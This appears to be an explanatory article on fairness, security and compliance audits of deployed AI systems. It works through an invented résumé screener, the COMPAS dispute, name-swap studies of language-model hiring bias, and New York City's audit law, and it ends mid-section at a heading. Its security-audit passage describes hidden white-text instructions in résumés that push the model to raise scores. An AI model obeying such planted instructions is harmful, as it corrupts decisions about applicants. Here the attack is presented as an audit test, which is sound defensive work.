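# Fairness, security and compliance audits of deployed AI systems: what they test, how findings are recorded, and how they should lead to incident response

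## What an audit of an AI system is and what counts as evidence

In an audit of an AI system, someone with a stated degree of independence assesses a defined target against stated criteria in order to hold the system's owner to account. Audits are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety, but recent for AI. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) counted 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that only some AI audits led to the accountability they aimed for.

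Three kinds of audit produce evidence about AI systems already in use. Fairness audits measure whether a system treats groups of people differently. Security audits look for ways to make a system misbehave or leak information, and compliance audits check the system and its operator against laws, standards or stated policies. Responsibility for the results usually falls on both the developer, which builds the system or model, and the deployer, which uses it on real people or tasks.

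Suppose an employer buys a résumé-screening assistant from a software company. The software company built the assistant on a large language model (a program that produces text in response to text) that it rents from a third firm. For each application, the assistant sends the model the résumé, the job description and a fixed set of written instructions (the prompt), and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. Applicants who score 70 or more go to a recruiter. The others get a rejection email.

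### The parts of an audit

Birhane and colleagues define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Under this definition, tests by the engineers who built the system aren't audits because they aren't independent, though tests by a separate department of the same company can qualify. Experiments on hypothetical models that researchers train themselves don't qualify because they have no identified target. A paper that measures bias in the abstract, without aiming to hold anyone accountable, is research rather than an audit.

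An audit needs to define the limits of its target. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) include the locations, activities and time period under review in an audit's scope. For the invented screener, the target might be version 3.2 of the assistant, as the employer used it on warehouse applications from January to June.

The criterion is the rule, threshold or expectation against which the auditor judges what they observe. It can come from a law, a published standard or the organisation's own policy, and the choice can decide the result. US courts use a tool called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS and argued that its false positive rate (the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had rated high-risk) was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that COMPAS met another test of fairness,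 calibration, under which a given score means the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show that auditors can reach opposite conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the criterion.

A finding is a recorded gap between the criterion and what the auditor observed, together with the evidence for it. ISO's definition also includes results that meet the criterion. The last part is the audience, which may be the audited organisation's lawyers and engineers, a regulator or the public. Different audiences may get different documents. For example, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable models, proposes giving the full report to the board and a redacted one to outsiders.

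Older auditing professions have detailed rules on evidence. GAO's *Requirements*, from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits public programmes, requires evidence to be both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficient means there is enough of it, and appropriate means it is relevant to the question, valid as a measure of what it is meant to represent, and reliable, in that repeated or independent checks agree. A large volume of evidence cannot make up for a lack of relevance, validity or reliability. For example, ten thousand test résumés that all follow one template would be poor evidence if real applicants write differently.

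GAO sorts evidence into physical, documentary and testimonial. For the screener, the auditor's own test submissions come closest to physical evidence, because the auditor observes the result directly. Logs, contracts and configuration files are documentary evidence, and interviews with recruiters are testimonial. GAO generally trusts direct observation more than indirect reports, and knowledgeable outsiders more than the audited body's managers. A developer's statement that applicants' names have no effect on scores is therefore weak evidence until the auditor submits pairs of identical résumés under different names and compares the results.

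Some evidence exists only if the system's builders planned for it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" to mean the design features and organisational processes that make an audit possible. If the employer had deleted the scores of everyone it rejected, no auditor could reconstruct how the screener had treated them.

### What an audit is not

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use mostly to compare models. *Audit Cards* (2025) distinguishes the evaluation, which is the test itself, from the audit, which is the formal process in which an organisation runs the test. A benchmark score can therefore be evidence in an audit, but on its own it is not tied to a particular employer's obligations, and nobody is accountable for it.

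Continuous monitoring tracks a running system for changes. The employer might chart the screener's weekly pass rate for each group and send an alert when a rate falls. According to Brundage and colleagues, monitoring can complement audits by revealing that an earlier audit conclusion no longer holds. But an audit requires independent judgement, which is missing when the deployer maintains and interprets the chart itself.

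A risk assessment before release is a forecast. Canada, for example, requires federal institutions to complete a questionnaire before they put an automated decision system into production. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, count 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. They also call tests before deployment "prospective audits", so the boundary between an assessment and an audit is partly a convention. The practical difference is that before release there are no records of real decisions to check.

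In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for checks on a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and use "assurance" for reviews that also cover how an organisation builds and runs the system. They acknowledge that other researchers call both audits. The broader usage suits compliance work better because much of what a compliance auditor examines is process, such as who approves a change, who reviews rejections and what the software logs.

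### Three audits of the invented screener

A fairness auditor might check whether the screener advances women and men at similar rates, preferably using the employer's records of real applications. The auditor might report that the screener advanced 50% of the men and 35% of the women who applied for warehouse jobs between January and June. The impact ratio (one group's rate divided by the highest group's rate) would then be 0.70, below the audit's criterion of 0.80.

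A security auditor tests what an attacker could make the system do. For example, the auditor would try many variants of a résumé with hidden instructions to the model, in white text that no recruiter would notice, to see whether an applicant could raise a score this way. The auditor would also test the software around the model, including the program that extracts text from uploaded files and the connection to the applicant database, through which a crafted résumé might expose someone else's details. If the employer's policy says that no text from an applicant may alter the scoring instructions, a finding might be that 12 of 40 weak résumés passed the threshold of 70 after the auditor added hidden text.

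A compliance auditor might check whether recruiters carried out the weekly review of rejected applications that company policy requires. Most of the evidence would be notices to applicants, logs, written policies, and records of whether each control operated. If the logs showed no review in 5 of 26 weeks, the auditor would record five deviations, which are cases in which a required control was missing or did not operate.

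Fairness, security and compliance audits overlap. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias before first use and every year after. The bias test is a fairness audit, but an employer's failure to commission it or publish the summary would be a compliance finding. Security audits can also be compulsory. Cen and Alur list a California privacy law that requires a yearly cybersecurity audit from businesses whose data processing poses significant risks to consumers. If a hiring tool disclosed one applicant's address to another, a security auditor could record it as a software weakness, and a compliance auditor could record it as a breach of the privacy policy.

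### Who audits, and what they can see

Auditors differ in their ties to the audited organisation and in how much of the system they can examine. With black-box access, an auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some documents or internals, and white-box access includes the full model, code and data. The table below uses the access levels from Vadlamani and colleagues, and its last column applies them to the invented screener.

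| Auditor | Tie to the audited organisation | Usual access | Possible work on the screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Employed by it | White-box | Inspect the prompt, code and score history |
| Hired outside auditor | Paid by it | Grey-box | Test a copy of the system and analyse outcome data under contract |
| Regulator | Legal authority over it | Grey-box or white-box | Demand logs and policies |
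| Independent researcher or journalist | None | Black-box | Send invented applications through the public form |

Internal teams can realistically have white-box access at a company that trains its own models, but not at the employer here. The employer's staff could see their own records and settings, and the developer's staff could see the prompt and the code, but neither could inspect the internals of the model that the developer rents.

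Sources use the same names for different kinds of auditors. Birhane and colleagues call a firm hired by the employer it audits an "internal" auditor, because a contract ties it to its target. Cen and Alur call the same firm "external". ISO would probably call it a third party, a term that Cen and Alur use only for regulators, journalists and others whom the target has not hired. Asking who chose the auditor, who pays it, and who can stop publication is safer than relying on these labels.

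A hired auditor has access to data that outsiders cannot get, but depends on the client for payment. Independent researchers choose their own targets and methods, but Birhane and colleagues note that these researchers struggle to obtain information and risk retaliation from the company once they publish.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it lets auditors attribute what they observe to the system itself and use one procedure on systems of very different design, without requiring the developer to reveal trade secrets. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for more, because auditors can mount stronger attacks with access to the model's internals and aim tests better with the developer's documents and internal test results. The two positions are closer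 than that title suggests, since Cen and Alur treat black-box access as a minimum and accept that it cannot show a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice.

### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 schemes for reporting problems in AI systems and then designed a reporting form of their own. The 12 schemes differ widely in what they accept. The authors' broadest term is "flaw", which they define as any condition or behaviour that allows someone or something to violate a safety, security or other policy, whether or not harm has occurred. The invented screener has a flaw if it marks applicants down for parental leave when the employer's policy is to ignore such gaps.

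A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as the screener following instructions in hidden text. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, with or without an attacker. For example, it is a hazard if the firm that owns the language model can replace it without notice while the threshold stays at 70. Longpre and colleagues, however, define both terms in the same words and separate them by profession, since safety engineers use "hazard" and security specialists use "vulnerability". Their form sorts reports by whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it.

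An incident is a real event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, loss or a policy violation. For example, if the model changed one night and the screener wrongly rejected 200 qualified people the next day, that would be an incident.

Most audit findings are not yet incidents, because of how auditors work. The security auditor's 40 résumés were invented, so no applicant lost a job to the hidden text. The five reviews that recruiters missed may have let a bad rejection stand or may have made no difference. Fairness audits of real records are the main exception, since the people in the data actually applied and got an answer. *Name it to tame it*, which sets out definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes any breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental or labour rights among the harms that make an event an incident. On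 that definition, unlawful discrimination against past applicants is already an incident when the auditor finds it. A low impact ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law, but it is a reason for the employer to find out quickly.

### Why deployment changes the object

The screener that rejects people consists of a language model, the prompt, the résumés that arrive, the threshold, the software that connects them, and the recruiters who act on the scores. If the employer raises the threshold from 70 to 75, the pass rates of two groups may change by different amounts, even though the model is the same. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole system.

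An audit's target also includes the people who use the system, but auditors often leave them out. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied audits of software that US forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA samples. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample and enter that number into the software, and the estimate strongly affects the output. Testing under the relevant standard is meant to cover the whole system, including the analysts. All five audit reports they examined could pass as compliant with the standard, even though the audits mainly measured the software. The researchers warn of audit washing, in which a weak or narrow audit lends credibility to a system it did not adequately test.

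An AI system and its use also change after an audit. Developers update models and the software around them, and applicants change how they write. Vadlamani and colleagues add that users adapt their behaviour to a system's outputs. For instance, recruiters might stop reading the résumés of applicants who score highly. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

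An auditor therefore has to record more than a product name to identify exactly which system they tested. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a reported flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was, but most reporting schemes ask only for the model's name. For the screener, an auditor would also have to record the prompt, the threshold and the dates. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's advanced model is fully credible only if an auditor has examined that model too. Neither the employer nor the software company in the example could arrange that alone.

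## How a fairness audit measures bias

A fairness auditor chooses which decision to examine and which groups to compare, works out who belongs to each group, and picks a metric. The auditor then computes the metric, tests whether chance could explain the result, and looks for causes. The metric is simple to compute, but the earlier choices can change the result.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women applied for office jobs through the invented résumé screener over six months, and it advanced 300 of the men and 184 of the women to a recruiter.

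### Choosing the decision and the groups

The decision could be the screener's pass or fail, or the final job offer. These can give different results, because recruiters may widen or offset a gap that the screener created. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination, starts from the end result. In the 2024 text of its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the EEOC expects an employer to check the components of a hiring process when the whole process has an adverse impact, meaning that it selects one group at a substantially lower rate. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, federal agencies usually don't ask about the components. An auditor who checked only the end result could miss a biased screener if recruiters offset its effect.

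The guidelines call for records by sex and by a short list of racial and ethnic groups. An auditor can also look at combinations, such as Black women over 50, because a screener might treat women and Black applicants acceptably on average and still reject most Black women. But combined groups are small, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard metrics often flag gaps in them that are essentially noise.

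The easiest way to learn group membership is to ask applicants on a voluntary form, but many leave the question blank. The audits that New York City requires also have this problem. When answers are missing, an auditor may guess sex or race from names. Wrong guesses mix the groups and usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 10% of the people the auditor counted as men were women, 10% of those counted as women were men, and the mistakes were unrelated to who advanced. True selection rates of 30% for men and 23% for women would appear as 29.3% and 23.7%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.77 to 0.81, enough to pass the usual US test.

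Under the guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact on a group if the employer kept no records and the group is underrepresented in the job.

### Choosing a metric

The table gives the common metrics as they would apply to the screener.

| Metric | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Applicants advanced ÷ all applicants in the group | Decisions and group membership |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | The same |
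| False positive rate | Unqualified applicants advanced ÷ all unqualified applicants in the group | Also who was really qualified |
| False negative rate | Qualified applicants rejected ÷ all qualified applicants in the group | The same |
| Calibration | Among applicants with a given score, qualified ÷ all, which should match across groups | Also the scores |

A "positive" is whatever the system is built to detect, so a positive result can help or harm the person, depending on the use. In hiring, a false negative harms the applicant by rejecting someone who was qualified. When a court uses a system to predict reoffending, the defendant is harmed by a false positive, which wrongly predicts that they will reoffend.

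Some fairness criteria require a metric to be equal across groups. Statistical parity requires equal selection rates. Equalized odds requires equal false positive and true positive rates (the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate).

Hiring audits mostly use selection rates because employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed. An auditor could estimate error rates by asking experts to re-rate a sample of rejected résumés with the names hidden, but the estimates would depend on the experts' judgement.

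### Computing it and testing for chance

In the example, the selection rate is 300 ÷ 1,000 = 0.30 for men and 184 ÷ 800 = 0.23 for women. The impact ratio is 0.23 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.77. The screener therefore fails the four-fifths rule in the EEOC guidelines, under which US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

The auditor still has to ask whether a screener that treated men and women alike could have produced this gap by luck. A two-proportion test compares the gap with the amount of random variation that samples of this size would show:

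z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined, 484 ÷ 1,800 or about 0.269. The denominator is about 0.021, so z is 0.07 ÷ 0.021, or about 3.3. By convention, auditors call a result statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in a thousand samples.

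The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the auditor can be confident that the screener favours men, but less confident that its long-run ratio is below 0.80.

The four-fifths rule and the test for chance can disagree, as these invented cases show.

| Applicants | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 men, 20 women | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 0.70 | 1.0 |
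| 1,000 men, 800 women | 300 (30%) | 184 (23%) | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 (45%) | 0.90 | 7.1 |

The smallest sample fails the rule, but the ratio would have been 0.80 if one more woman had advanced. A screener that gave every applicant the same 50% chance of advancing would still fail the rule about 46% of the time with 20 men and 20 women. The largest sample passes comfortably, even though chance is a very implausible explanation for its gap. At the men's rate, 500 more women would have advanced.

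Under the EEOC's guidelines, a gap smaller than the fixed threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not significant. When samples are too small, agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure in similar use elsewhere. Ferrara would replace the fixed threshold with a method that uses a conventional significance test for large groups and Bayesian inference for small ones. The method also identifies the smallest gap that a group of a given size could reveal. With 20 men and 20 women, the data usually can't show whether there is adverse impact.

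The rule's legal status is changing. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rely on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. In July the EEOC published plans to rescind them, with final action projected for November 2026, to take effect from January 2027. But National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that the statute itself makes employers liable for adverse impact, so private plaintiffs and state regulators could still pursue them after the guidelines are rescinded. The four-fifths calculation would also remain a useful rough measure of the size of a gap.

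### Looking for causes

An employer cannot tell from a significant gap alone what to fix, or whether to withdraw the screener. Men and women may have applied for different jobs. Suppose the employer had two openings, and the screener advanced 40% of applicants for the first and 20% for the second, regardless of sex. If 500 men and 120 women applied for the first job, and the other 500 men and 680 women applied for the second, the screener would advance 200 + 100 = 300 men and 48 + 136 = 184 women. Those are the totals in the example, even though men and women advanced at the same rate for each job.

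Auditors can make the same comparison for qualifications, experience or location. Ferrara describes a method for systems whose scoring formula the auditor cannot see. The auditor removes the part of the ranking that legitimate features explain, then tests whether group membership is associated with what remains.

Deciding which features are legitimate is difficult. If the screener marks applicants down for parental leave, and the auditor compares only people with equally long gaps in employment, the disadvantage to women will disappear from the results. The auditor can't use statistics to determine whether an employment gap is a fair reason to reject someone.

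### Why auditors disagreed about COMPAS

In the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica relied on false positive rates, measured among people who did not reoffend, while the developer, Northpointe, relied on calibration, measured among people who received a given score. Vadlamani and colleagues report that the auditing tool AVOIR validated both sides' claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

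The COMPAS result reflects a general constraint. When two groups reoffend at different overall rates (their base rates), a tool usually cannot be calibrated and also have equal error rates. In the invented example below, a tool sorts 100 defendants from each group into high-risk and low-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffended | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
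| Low-risk defendants who reoffended | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The tool is calibrated because, in both groups, people rated "high-risk" have a 60% chance of reoffending and people rated "low-risk" have a 20% chance. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B.

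The reason is a relationship that follows from the definitions. Let b be the base rate and v the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend. Then:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate)

Two groups can differ in their base rate, which is the share of people who have the outcome a tool predicts. If they do, and the false negative rate and the share of "high-risk" people who have the outcome are the same in both groups, the false positive rates must differ unless the tool makes no mistakes. A developer could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but "high-risk" would then mean a different likelihood of the outcome in each.

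The calculation also doesn't show which metric matters more. A judge who reads a score has reason to want calibration, and a defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate. Some of the difference in base rates comes from policing if an auditor counts new arrests as reoffending and police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct.

### Matched inputs

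The second main method compares two versions of the same person, rather than different people as the metrics so far do. For example, an auditor submits many pairs of résumés that differ only in the name or another detail that signals the person's group. A consistent difference in the results must therefore come from that detail.

Social scientists developed this method to test human employers. In an experiment published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives the advantage for distinctively White names as 1.6 percentage points after adjustment for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points for the same experiment.

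Gao and colleagues applied the design to 14 language models. They built pairs of candidates for 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. Each model evaluated 24,024 pairs.

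GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. The paper suggests that changes in how companies train models after the initial training explain the reversal, but it did not test this explanation and included only one model from the older generation.

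Matched pairs need a test for chance designed for them, such as McNemar's test. It uses only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers, because the other pairs don't favor either candidate. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White-named candidate got an interview in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. If names made no difference, the two counts should be about equal.

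The four-fifths rule would rarely flag these gaps, though it is more sensitive when few people pass. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91% of candidates, so a gap of 2.12 points gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. Claude 3 Haiku answered yes for only 25% and favoured women by 5.8 points, so the ratio for men is about 0.79, just below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive wording. For example, a male version might call the candidate "decisive" and a female version "empathetic". Five models then estimated salaries in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to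 2.82%. The role with fairness training widened the gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

To separate the causes, the researchers swapped the names and the wording independently in 300 of the résumés. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in every model they tested this way. The male name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but only one of four in the senior role. Where that effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed everything together and attributed the whole gap to the name would therefore have misattributed much of it.

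Names are imperfect signals of group membership, even on their own. Keita and colleagues note that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, and they used hundreds of names per group so that no single name could drive the result. They also asked four models which group each version belonged to. The models nearly always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but correctly identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

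The two studies found opposite gender biases in GPT-4o-mini. It favoured women by 1.85 points when Gao and colleagues asked it whom to interview, but predicted higher salaries for men when Keita and colleagues asked what candidates would earn. The descriptive wording may explain some of this difference, but the two teams also asked for different outputs. Results also depend on the prompt. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, which Keita and colleagues review, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic context, and gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates appeared. An auditor of the invented screener would therefore have to run matched résumés through the employer's own prompt, job descriptions and threshold, rather than rely on a published result for the underlying model.

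### What each method misses

Matched inputs can reveal unequal treatment that selection rates hide. Suppose the women who apply for a job are better qualified than the men, and without names the screener would advance 35% of the women and 30% of the men. If female names lower the women's rate by 5 percentage points, both groups pass at 30% and the impact ratio is 1.0. Pairs of résumés that are identical except for the name would show the penalty. This test requires only black-box access and no records of real applicants.

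However, matched inputs miss any disadvantage that comes from the rest of the résumé. If the screener marks down gaps for parental leave, "Emily" and "Ryan" with the same gap lose the same number of points, and the test finds no difference. Selection rates would show one, because more women than men have such gaps. Outcome statistics also cover the real applicant pool and, if the auditor includes final offers, the recruiters' decisions.

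Both methods usually report averages, which can hide instability. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the model GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, or almost 12%. The differences were split almost equally between the two directions, so the net gap was only 0.16 points. A small net gap does not help an applicant who loses an interview because of a name. Some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which an auditor can measure by submitting the same résumé twice. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found a related pattern in nearly one million résumé summaries. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely stable but the evaluative language shifted, mostly at the extremes. They warn that a conventional fairness audit might not detect this instability.

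### Whether parity is the right thing to measure

Parity metrics don't measure validity, which is whether the screener picks out people who can do the job. If the screener advanced 30% of applicants at random, men and women would pass at nearly the same rate, but the employer would learn nothing about who could do the job. A gap, meanwhile, might reflect a skill the job requires. The US Department of Justice also objects that the EEOC guidelines exposed employers to liability for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race.

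A failed ratio is supposed to start an inquiry into the selection procedure's validity. Under Title VII, once a plaintiff shows that a procedure causes a disparate impact, the employer has to prove that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the guidelines, the employer can do this by showing that scores predict job performance, that the test's content represents the work, or that the test measures characteristics important to doing the job well. The employer should also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

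The two sides disagree less about validity than about the other issues. When the US federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its hiring rules after the Justice Department's opinion, it kept the requirement that employment practices be job-related. The two sides still disagree about whether unequal results alone should oblige an employer to prove that its practices meet that requirement. Unequal results seem a reasonable trigger for an audit, since the employer can examine the screener and an applicant can't. But the objection is fair when an auditor reports only a ratio, because the employer could then improve the ratio without fixing the screener.

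Fairness in the process is harder to measure. Ferrara points out that a system can reach equal outcomes through unequal reasoning, for example by giving women more credit than men for one feature and less for another. He proposes calculating how much each feature contributed to each decision, then training a second model to predict a person's group from those contributions alone. If it predicts better than chance, the system is treating the groups differently. This test would still not show whether rejected applicants can learn the reason or correct a résumé the software misread. The screener could have equal selection rates and a good validity study and still offer them neither.

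## What New York City's mandatory hiring audits have shown

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers have to publish the results, so outsiders can read audits that companies would normally keep private.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed this definition in its rules. A tool counts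 only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

The law would cover the hypothetical résumé screener because it rejects everyone who scores below 70. If recruiters instead read every résumé and treated the score as one of several equally weighted factors, the law would not apply to the same software.

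The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer can still choose and hire the auditor.

For a tool that makes pass-or-fail decisions, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scored above the median for all applicants.

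Auditors normally have to use records from the tool's real use ("historical data"). They can pool records from several employers, but an employer that has already used the tool can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records. Auditors may use other data ("test data") when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but the rules do not define "statistically significant".

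Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. The summary must give the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's size and rate.

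The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

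Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An example in DCWP's rules shows a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published this result could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other anti-discrimination laws. Some news outlets nevertheless reported in 2023 that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of bias.

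### What the published audits reported

The city keeps no central collection of the audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for them. They searched employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, and auditors' websites, then compared their list with those of other researchers. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

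In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The researchers also counted the results by sex, by race and by combinations of the two as separate sets, and 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone, so the invented screener, with a ratio of 0.77 for women, would have been unusual. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The other sets followed no clear pattern.

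The 53% figure does not show that half of the tools were biased, because an audit can compare 14 combinations of sex and race, some of them very small. It also divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, which may be partly due to luck. In another of DCWP's worked examples, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Advancing one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules do not require auditors to test whether such differences are statistically significant.

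Readers also lacked more basic information.

| Problem | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Sex or race missing for some applicants | 83% |
| No job or position identified | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| No auditor named | 3.4% |

The law defines the impact ratio as a group's rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it should never exceed 1. Auditors reported ratios above 1 mostly because they differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. In some reports, the selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table.

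The metric for scoring tools can also hide a gap, because it compares how often each group scores above the median, and employers set their own cut-offs, which are rarely the median. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 men and 400 of the 800 women who applied through the invented screener scored above the median. The scoring rate would be 50% for both, and the impact ratio would be 1.0. But at the employer's actual cut-off of 70, the screener advanced 30% of the men and 23% of the women.

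### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Auditors leave applicants out of the calculation when nobody recorded their sex or race. In several audits these applicants far outnumbered the ones whom the auditor could classify. To show how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

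Here n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of them who advanced, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The lower limit applies if all x of these applicants belonged to the group and were rejected, and the upper limit applies if they all belonged to it and advanced.

In the invented example, the screener advanced 184 of 800 women. Suppose another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The women's selection rate would then lie between 184 ÷ 1,000 = 0.184 and 384 ÷ 1,000 = 0.384. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.30 gives an impact ratio between about 0.61 and 1.28, compared with the 0.77 that the employer would publish. At the upper end, women would have the higher selection rate and the men's ratio would be 0.78, so the auditor could not tell which sex was at a disadvantage.

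On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. The share fell to 28% when they divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known applicants. In the example, about 89 of the 200 would then be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.69 and 1.02. Both shares include ratios already published as below 0.8, and neither is an estimate of how many tools would fail.

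The 70% assumption is also not quite the worst case, because it holds the other groups' rates fixed. If all 200 unknown applicants were men who advanced, the men's rate would rise to 500 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.42, and the women's ratio would fall to 0.55.

An auditor can easily narrow the range because the employer knows whether each unknown applicant advanced. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report this. If the screener had advanced 50 of the 200, the possible range would shrink from 0.55–1.28 to about 0.58–1.06. This is still too wide to settle the question, so an employer with many blank forms would need to persuade more applicants to answer.

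### Data from somewhere else

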